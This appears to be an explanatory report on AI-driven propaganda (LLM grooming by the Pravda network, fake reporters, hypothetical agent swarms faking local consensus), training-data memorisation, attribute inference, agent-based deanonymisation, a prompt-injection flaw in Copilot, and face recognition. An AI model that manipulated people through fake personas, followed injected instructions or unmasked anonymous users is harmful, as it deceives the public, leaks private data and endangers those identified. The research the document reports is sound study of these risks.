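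An Iranian operation came closer to solving the distribution problem. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Editors at some legitimate outlets thought they were dealing with freelancers and published the stories, which gave the operatives an audience they didn't have on their own. It is unknown how many people read the stories or whether they changed any reader's opinion.

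### Getting chatbots to repeat propaganda

Propagandists can also reach people by getting a popular chatbot to repeat their claims. Researchers suspect that this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report held by the AI Incident Database. Yet one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Publishing so many articles for so few readers is one reason to think they are meant for machines.

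The suspected method, which the American Sunlight Project named "LLM grooming", could work in two ways. A company might train a model on the articles, so that the model learns their claims. Or a chatbot might search the web when someone asks a question, find a Pravda article and use it in the answer. The second way is much quicker, because an article can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it.

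In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

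Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of the Pravda network to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Someone who asks a chatbot about a well-known Russian claim gets an answer based on the many articles that debunk it. But if they ask about a supposed laboratory in a particular Armenian town, the only pages that mention it may belong to the Pravda network. The citations in the study came almost entirely from narrow questions like this, which Alyukov and colleagues took as evidence against grooming, because they thought grooming would affect all kinds of question.

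Their numbers are more convincing than that inference. As Lawfare points out, a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose, and may even invent a subject so that nobody else has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that people can create voids artificially. If so, grooming works, but only on obscure subjects. Four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites used them to support a false claim, and about ten more said there were "conflicting reports". That may be enough for a propagandist who only wants to create doubt. But few people ask about such obscure subjects, so the harm is probably small for now.

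American campaigners have begun to pursue the same goal openly. Xinhua reports that Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them, while a conservative group studies which sources the models cite. It is legitimate for a candidate to publish a clear account of her policies where a chatbot will find it, but the same techniques also work for false accounts.

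The potential audience is hard to estimate. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But in a survey by a political consultants' foundation, cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI summary in a search engine, which people may not think of as using a chatbot. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of an election, rather than advice on how to vote. In one audit that Bode and Groome describe, most answers about how, when and where to vote were 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish.

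### Swarms of AI personas

Some researchers expect AI to change influence operations much more once agents can run the fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including David Rand, 2025) warns that cooperating AI agents could imitate how people behave in groups and manipulate beliefs across whole populations.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risk in Africa, defines a swarm more exactly as several AI agents that keep lasting identities, act on shared information, adapt to people's reactions, and pursue a common goal with some independence from their operators. An ordinary botnet lacks most of these features because its accounts follow a script. Fake personas with distinct characters aren't a swarm either if people still direct them.

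The contractor could use a swarm of AI agents to run forty invented residents on the town's online forum. One posts a complaint about lorries outside the school and gets sympathetic replies from real parents. In response, and without instructions from anyone, several other agents post about lorries in different words over the next few days, while one whose argument about property prices got little support drops the subject. A real resident who reads the forum may conclude that most of the town wants the bypass.

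AI agents that create the false impression of a majority could influence even readers who never talk to them, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think.

The warning about AI swarms is still based mainly on what their components can do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes memory, adaptive planning, consistent personas and communication between agents as already emerging, but says nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report had automated some logins and replies, but people still gave the instructions. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the eventual impact is "not predetermined".

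A swarm would also need real people to talk to. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the network analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of their attention came from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Better agents might join real communities instead of talking to one another, and the danger probably depends on whether they can do so unnoticed.

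### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many people expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2024. Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory, or effective compared with material made by people. They cite two reviews from 2025, Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* and one by Brennen and colleagues whose title ends in "We're Still Working in the Dark". The second title suggests that researchers lacked the data to look properly, in which case the limited evidence is less reassuring.

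AI was much more prominent in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in 2024, according to CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026). For 2026, it counted close to 300 such advertisements and more than $187 million spent on promoting them. One depicted the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards reading "Celebrate 9/11", and another depicted the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

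More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. El-Sayed and Talarico both won. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle suggests that the ads were often too absurd to work and voters respond better to true stories told by real people. A Texas voter remembered thinking the ads were "so clearly fake", but couldn't recall what any of them were about.

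The evidence doesn't fully support the headlines, though. Most polls had predicted a large Democratic victory, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, thinks a fake image can stay in someone's mind even if they know it is fake. The advertisements may also improve. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers would be unable to tell fake from real. Only about 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements.

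The spending fits the view that distribution is the expensive part. AI may have saved the campaigns the cost of a film crew, but they still paid an average of more than $600,000 to show each advertisement to people.

Foreign operations seem to have mattered even less. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but the efforts appeared minimal overall, and the expected surge around election day did not come. In early October, Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, targeted the American, Israeli and upcoming French elections at once. It used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X, and more than 1,000 bots to promote them. Most of the stories by Iran's invented reporters were about relations between Iran and the United States, and they became more frequent after the two countries went to war in February, so their purpose may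 have had little to do with the midterms.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can also help people dismiss real evidence against them. If a resident records a councillor taking money from a contractor, the councillor can now claim that AI made the recording instead of explaining it. He doesn't need to prove this, as long as enough voters are unsure.

This tactic requires no technical skill or distribution network, since news reports about the recording will also include the denial. The denial becomes more plausible with every deepfake people hear about. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that the larger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which can't be seen in election results.

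Technology can't yet reliably settle such disputes. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the usual test collections. Chatbots are also unreliable. When researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had produced the material themselves.

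There is less evidence on how often false denials succeed, or on how much of any fall in trust comes from deepfakes rather than from politics in general. Warnings about fakes may also reduce trust. Alyukov and colleagues cite research showing that alarm about disinformation can make people trust the media less and doubt credible reports.

### Small effects or hidden ones?

Sceptics think AI propaganda has had little effect because cheaper content does little to help it reach or persuade people. There was already more political content than anyone could read, and distributing it often costs more than making it. People who do see it also see rival messages. Bengio and colleagues note that changing one's mind, or being wrong, has greater consequences in life than in an experiment. Someone in a paid survey who accepts a false claim about a local factory can forget it the next day, but if she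 repeats it to a neighbour who works there, the neighbour will correct her.

Sceptics also cite Meta's own account of the 2024 elections, which found that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading was AI-generated. The figure suggests that people can mislead one another without AI, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one company and predates the surge in AI advertising. It includes only material that someone both flagged as misleading and recognised as AI-made, and a well-written AI comment looks like any other comment. It also doesn't measure how many people saw each item.

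Those who worry more reply that successful covert operations are hard to observe. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and careless ones are the easiest to catch. The Chinese operators used models on their own computers, where no AI company could watch them. Propaganda in private messaging groups is harder to trace than public posts. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some operations may come to light much later and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet. Fewer people are also looking, because the American government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025 and several social media companies have cut their safety staff.

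This reply shows that the true effect could be larger than the measured one, but it gives no reason to think that it is enormous. Propagandists also have an incentive to exaggerate their influence. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often do this to justify their budgets, so even a leaked report of success would prove little. The midterms turned out as the polls had predicted, which makes a large last-minute shift unlikely but doesn't rule out a gradual one, because the polls would have included any change that propaganda had caused over the previous year.

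### From reach to votes

A simple calculation shows why sceptics put so much emphasis on distribution:

votes moved = electorate × share reached × share who engage × effect on vote choice × share of the effect that lasts

The experimental results can't be used directly in this formula because they measure changes in attitude, not votes. A voter whose support for a candidate falls from 80 to 70 will almost certainly still vote for her, while one who moves from 49 to 51 may switch. An average change of several points could therefore produce many new votes or hardly any, depending on how many people were undecided at the start. Some of those who change their minds also won't vote.

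The table below is an illustration for a state with five million voters, and nearly all of its numbers are assumptions. It assumes that two in every hundred people who engage with the propaganda change their vote, and that a third of these changes last until election day, a fraction taken from the one-month follow-ups in the experiments. The first column of figures is for a post with 30,000 views, in line with the more successful posts in OpenAI's cases, and assumes that each view came from a different voter in the state. The second is for a covert network far larger than any described above. The last is for a hypothetical popular chatbot that favours one candidate. It uses Pew's 8% for the chatbot's reach and assumes that a quarter of those users ask about something other than plain facts.

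| | One successful post | Very large covert network | Slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 0.6% | 10% | 8% |
| Voters reached | 30,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Share who engage | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of those who change their vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of changes that last | One third | One third | One third |
| Votes moved | 10 | About 170 | About 670 |

Each switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so even the slanted chatbot would change it by only about 1,300 votes, or less than 0.03% of the electorate. That could still decide a very close race. The change would be three times as large if people had the conversations just before the election and the effect had no time to fade. It could be even larger in a vote on an obscure local question.

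Because the formula multiplies its factors, a propagandist gains as much from doubling the reach as from doubling the persuasive effect. Better models help with persuasion, but in the known cases reach was the harder problem. A company that already has the audience, such as the owner of a widely used chatbot or social media feed, would not face that problem if it chose to favour one side. No company did so in the operations described above.

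## What can AI reveal or work out about a person?

Personal data did little to make AI more persuasive, but people who obtain it can do other kinds of harm. A language model can repeat private details from its training text, guess facts that a person never stated, identify who is behind an anonymous account, or leak what its own users typed. Researchers have demonstrated all four, but nobody has counted how many people have been harmed. Identifying anonymous accounts is probably the most serious, because by early 2026 it cost a few dollars per attempt and worked with tools anyone could buy.

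### Passages that models memorise

Training makes a model better at predicting text. General patterns are enough to predict most text, but not the phone number that follows "call Margaret on". A model can only get better at predicting that number by storing it, which researchers call memorisation. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise passages that appear repeatedly in the training text.

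To test whether a model has memorized a passage, researchers usually take 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from its training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract training passages, including personal details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, a commercial product with safeguards.

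A match between a model's output and its training data doesn't always prove memorisation. For example, a model can complete "Yours" with "sincerely" because it has learned how letters usually end. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 with 5,000 that were too recent for it to have seen. When asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the old passages, and it reproduced new ones about a quarter as often. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the old passages and almost none of the new ones.

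This is a problem for privacy research, because an email address or phone number is only a few tokens long. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested Pythia, a family of older open models, on 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data, giving the models the text that came before each one. The largest model tested reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. It did best on email addresses, at nearly 20%.

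Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) think in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that results like this overstate memorisation, because the preceding text often gives the answer away. A model given a woman's name and university can guess her email address without having stored it. The researchers tested three older models in 32 languages, and the largest completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. Most of these successes came when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

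Clues can't explain every case. In an experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J, another older model, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. Its replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of its training data. Those emails repeat many addresses often. So models do memorise personal data, but probably mostly the details that their training text repeats.

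Tests of newer models fit this explanation, since the web contains a great many copies of Harry Potter but few copies of most people's phone numbers. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1, although most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report no personal information in the passages its models had memorised, even though its detection tool tends to flag too much.

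Google's result is reassuring about the average passage, but it is weaker evidence about a person whose details appear on hundreds of pages. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because companies seldom publish their training text.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to have it erased in some circumstances. If a trained model contains personal data, those rights may apply to the model as well as to its training text. This would be a serious problem for developers, who can't delete one person's data from billions of connection strengths as they would delete a row from a spreadsheet.

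Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, none of which refers to a particular person. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) instead treats a learned link between a person, a property and a value (for example, Margaret, phone number and the digits) as personal data if others could recover it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

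The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a position between these in its December 2024 opinion, deciding that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant.

That test depends on how hard it is to extract a passage, which varies enormously. If a model has a probability *p* of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, based on a comparison with a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹,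 someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be likely to see it. Under the board's test, a medical record that hard to extract would probably not count as personal data in the model.

Some lawyers would call that a mistake about what the model contains. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which concerns copyright, argues that memorised data are in the model before anyone extracts them, so a failed extraction doesn't show that they are absent. A German court took a similar view in a copyright case against OpenAI, and Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. But privacy law has a different purpose from copyright law, so it makes sense for a privacy test to depend on whether anyone could realistically learn something about the person.

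In the best-known privacy case against an AI company, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. The authority closed its investigation in December 2024, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month public information campaign. It objected that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis, had told people too little about this and had not checked users' ages. These complaints concern the company's conduct and would stand whether or not the model contains anyone's data, so the case did not settle whether it does. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court.

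### Training with a mathematical limit

Developers can also limit in advance how much a model learns from any one passage. The standard method is differential privacy, which compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra passage. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

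The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much difference the extra passage can make, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Apart from that allowance, the passage makes no difference when ε is 0. It can make a result up to about 7.4 times as likely when ε is 2, and up to about 22,000 times as likely when ε is 10.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that training without Margaret's post produces a model that completes her phone number correctly. If ε is 2, including her post can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. But if ten passages contain the number, the combined ε is 20, and the limit rises above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Differential privacy therefore protects a detail that appears once much better than one that has spread across the web.

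To train a model with differential privacy, developers cap how much any passage can change the model's connection strengths and add random noise to each update. Google trained a small model, VaultGemma, this way, with an ε of 2 for each passage. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation in a test on about a million training samples, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some.

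The noise added for differential privacy lowers a model's quality, because it also hides rare facts that the model ought to learn. Google estimated that its private model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A company competing to have the best chatbot is unlikely to accept that. Differential privacy also does nothing for someone whose posts a stranger pastes into a chatbot, because it limits only what a model learns in training.

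### Guessing what people never wrote

Suppose the woman with the allotment also mentions that the 7.10 ferry was full again and that she spent half-term marking. A reader could guess that she teaches in a British coastal town, and might identify the town from a ferry timetable. Working out unstated facts in this way is called attribute inference.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well language models could infer personal traits from Reddit comments. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the data as 520 profiles hand-labelled for eight traits: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time, and the best result when models had three guesses was 95%. The models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did.

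The method uses a simple prompt. The version in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step and give its three best guesses. Staab and colleagues also considered chatbots that draw out private facts through innocent-looking questions, which would not require finding any of the person's posts.

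The 84.6% partly measures agreement with the people who labelled the profiles, and they may have made mistakes too. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age or sex in the label beside their username. The researchers removed comments that gave the answer directly. Their system, which ran on GPT-4o, was right about age 80.8% of the time and about sex 88.5% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and random guessing would get sex right about half the time. But they show that the method works on long, messy histories.

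Khan and colleagues also traced each guess to the posts behind it. These made up about 3% of the typical user's posts, and removing them reduced the system's accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. Someone who wants to stay private may therefore be able to edit a few revealing posts and keep the rest. However, it is hard to know which posts to edit, since a complaint about a ferry can suggest where someone lives without mentioning an address.

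### How few facts single out one person

Information theory can measure how far each fact narrows the search. A fact true of a share *s* of the population supplies log₂(1/*s*) bits, so a fact that rules out half the candidates supplies one bit. Halving the world's 8 billion people 33 times leaves about one person, so about 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth.

The table applies this to the gardener, with a town of 100,000 people and invented but plausible shares.

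| Fact | Share of people | Bits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 80,000 | 16.3 | 100,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 50,000 |
| Is 43 years old | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 625 |
| Teaches in a primary school | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Rents an allotment | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

The five facts supply about 36 bits of information. A town this size would contain, on average, only 0.1 people who fit them by chance, so anyone who does fit is very probably the right woman.

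The bits can simply be added only when the facts are independent. Most primary school teachers are women, so once a stranger knows her job, her sex tells him very little more. The guesses may also be wrong. If a model gets each of the four facts below the first row right 85% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets all four right only about half the time. When it gets any of them wrong, the stranger finds nobody or the wrong woman.

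In 2000, long before today's chatbots, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Singling out one person in a postal area of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits of information, and a birth date and gender supply nearly 16.

### Naming the person behind an account

To identify the gardener, the stranger still needs a record that links the facts to a name, such as a school's staff page or an allotment society's newsletter. Checking such records by hand could take days, and few people were worth the effort, which protected most anonymous accounts. An AI agent with web search can check them in minutes.

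In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each person had written. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of its answers were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

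In a second experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One language model summarised each person's posts. A search program then picked the 100 most similar candidates, and more capable models chose the best one and rated their confidence in the match. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method, based on one used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1%.

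People who write more are easier to find. When the researchers matched Reddit users using only their comments about films, at 90% precision, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier targets than most, because somebody who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match. A system might name the right person for 45 of every 100 accounts with a match and wrongly name someone for 1 of every 100 without one. If 100 of 200 accounts had a match, it would produce 45 right names and 1 wrong one. If those 100 were among 10,000 accounts instead, it would still produce 45 right names, but 99 wrong ones.

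A cautious attacker can raise the threshold for accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would then still find about 9% of people at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is weak because it assumes roughly one false match per million accounts without a match, and they tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure a rate that low.

Redacted interviews are a more realistic test. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and believe they identified nine. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary person in such a collection,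 although nobody can be sure how many matches they missed.

To be certain of the correct answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best systems named 47% to 48% of these people. Some models named 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training, so memorisation can help expose someone even if the model never repeats a private passage.

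Defences helped only partly. After the researchers hid the names of people, places and organisations, at least one system could still identify 85.3% of a sample of previously identified interviews. Instructing the systems to respect privacy worked better, cutting accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the system had already found it during its search, and whoever runs the system may be able to read the search results.

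AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because each step, such as summarising a profile or ranking candidates, looks harmless by itself. Two of Wen and Li's five best systems also used models that anyone can download, so no company would be in a position to refuse. Websites can make it harder to copy posts in bulk, which would slow down someone who wants to unmask thousands of people but wouldn't stop a stalker who is interested in one person.

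### Chat logs, memories and agents

People tell chatbots things that they would never post, and a leak of those conversations reveals these things directly, without AI having to infer them. In the summer of 2025, search engines listed thousands of ChatGPT conversations for which users had created public links. Some of these users probably did not realise that strangers could find them. OpenAI removed the option that had made this possible.

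Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove it. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The general order lasted until September. The court later told OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

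Removing those details helps, but people may still be recognisable by what they ask about and how they ask it. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a method for matching anonymous conversations to earlier ones by the same user. Among about 30 programmers, the method recognised 50% to 75% in at least one conversation. Among groups of 500 to 1,500 general users, it recognised at most 10%. It wrongly accepted up to 10% of people who weren't in the group, so it is much less reliable than the best methods for public accounts. It links conversations to an account but doesn't by itself reveal the user's name.

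Chatbots increasingly keep notes on their users as well. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analyzes the memories ChatGPT had stored about a group of participants. Of these memories, 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information. Such notes save users from repeating themselves, but they also give anyone who gets into the account a summary of its owner.

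An agent can give away a secret that nobody told it outright, by connecting facts from separate conversations. In experiments in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), the system revealed a protected connection in 22.9% of cases when it had the full history, and in 13.9% and 11.1% with two memory systems that retrieved only selected notes. Giving an agent less to read seems to be a partial defence, though it also makes the assistant more forgetful.

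Outsiders can also trick an agent into passing on private data. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent reads them during an ordinary task and follows them as if they came from its user. In June 2025, security researchers disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which could have let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending a single email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. The risk is greatest when an agent can read private files, take in text from strangers and send messages, as most agents useful for office work can.

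### Counting the victims

Nearly all of these figures measure what a system can do. Lermen and colleagues avoided unmasking anonymous Hacker News and Reddit users because that would have caused the harm they were studying. The listed chats and the court order involved real people, but it is unknown how many of them were harmed. The roughly sixty privacy cases in the AI Incident Database are far too few to show how common such harm is.

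Victims are hard to count, partly because they rarely learn how someone found them. If a stalker turns up at a woman's allotment, she can't tell whether he used a chatbot, followed her there or spent a week reading her posts. The best evidence would be his chat history, which she can't see, though the AI company may have it.

Surveys of experts can't replace a count of privacy violations. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years, and privacy was not among the five they considered most severe. But the top of the severity scale was for harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Experts could reasonably rate privacy lower on that scale and still think violations are common.

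Some of the harm may fall on people who are never identified. Someone who believes a stranger could identify her for a few dollars may decide not to ask a forum about an illness or a violent partner. Lermen and colleagues list this chilling effect as a possible harm but did not measure it.

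## How is AI used to watch people and to fake their images?

A stranger can use a chatbot to identify the person behind an anonymous account for a few dollars. Police forces and governments use AI on a much larger scale, to check the face of everyone who walks down a street or to sort more messages than their staff could read. Face recognition is the best-documented of these uses. It has made few errors in recent British street deployments, but American police have jailed innocent people after searches wrongly matched them to suspects they resembled. AI also lets people without technical skill make sexual images of someone they know, and a European Union ban on systems that do this took effect in December 2026.

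### The labour of watching

Governments had cameras, phone taps and border records long before modern AI, but they needed staff to make use of them. Suppose an agency intercepts a million short messages a day. At ten seconds per message, reading them would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. A small language model that costs 20 cents per million tokens could process them all for $20, if each message and its instructions come to 100 tokens.

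AI also saves the work of cross-referencing, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name, the name to a car, and the car to the street where a meeting took place. An agency that needs several officers to follow one suspect has to choose its suspects carefully, but when following someone takes almost no work, the agency can watch people it has no particular reason to suspect.

### How a face becomes an alert

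Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, which is similar for different pictures of the same person. In live face recognition, the software does this for everyone who passes a camera and compares each result with the faces on a watchlist. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also means that the software misses more wanted people.

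As with anonymous accounts, even a low error rate can produce mostly false matches when the base rate, the share of people searched who are real targets, is low. Suppose police scan 100,000 faces, ten of those people are on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. It will flag about 100 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones, so a flagged person has at most a 9% chance of being wanted.

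| False match rate | Wanted people per 100,000 faces | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 23% |

The lower error rate in the table is roughly London's. The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) from 6 January to 7 September add up to about 4.1 million faces, 2,400 alerts, 13 confirmed false alerts and more than 1,200 arrests. The force also counted nearly 40 alerts as true without confirming them. If all of those were wrong, the error rate would be about one in 80,000 faces, still far lower than in the example. The record can't show how many wanted people the system missed.

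Facial recognition with a low error rate still doesn't help much in places where few wanted people pass. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial cost more than £320,000. The force replied that it had started with a limited watchlist and that its officers had made other arrests during the deployments.

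The length of the watchlist also matters, because each added face is another chance of a wrong match. London's watchlists held about 17,000 to 19,000 entries for most of the year, so one false alert per 300,000 faces scanned means about one per five billion comparisons. LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones* describes a trial the force began in November 2026 of a phone app that compares a suspect's face with about a million custody images. At the same error rate per comparison, about one search in 5,000 would produce a false match. This estimate is rough, because the app may use a different threshold and officers can take a clearer picture than a street camera.

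### Unequal errors

Errors don't fall equally on everyone. Eight of the ten people whom London's facial recognition system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, compared with about 1% if the share were 40%.

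Laboratory tests give clearer evidence because the testers know who is in each picture. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the National Physical Laboratory, which tests these systems for the British government, found strong results for some police algorithms but large demographic differences in an older one from Cognitec. The laboratory reported that, at one setting, the older algorithm produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The government plans to offer police forces a newer algorithm in 2027.

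### Wrongful arrests

The best-known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States began with retrospective searches, in which police take a picture from a crime scene and search a database of photographs for similar faces. These searches are riskier than live scanning because the picture is often poor, the database may hold millions of people, and the software can return the closest lookalike even when the culprit is not in the database.

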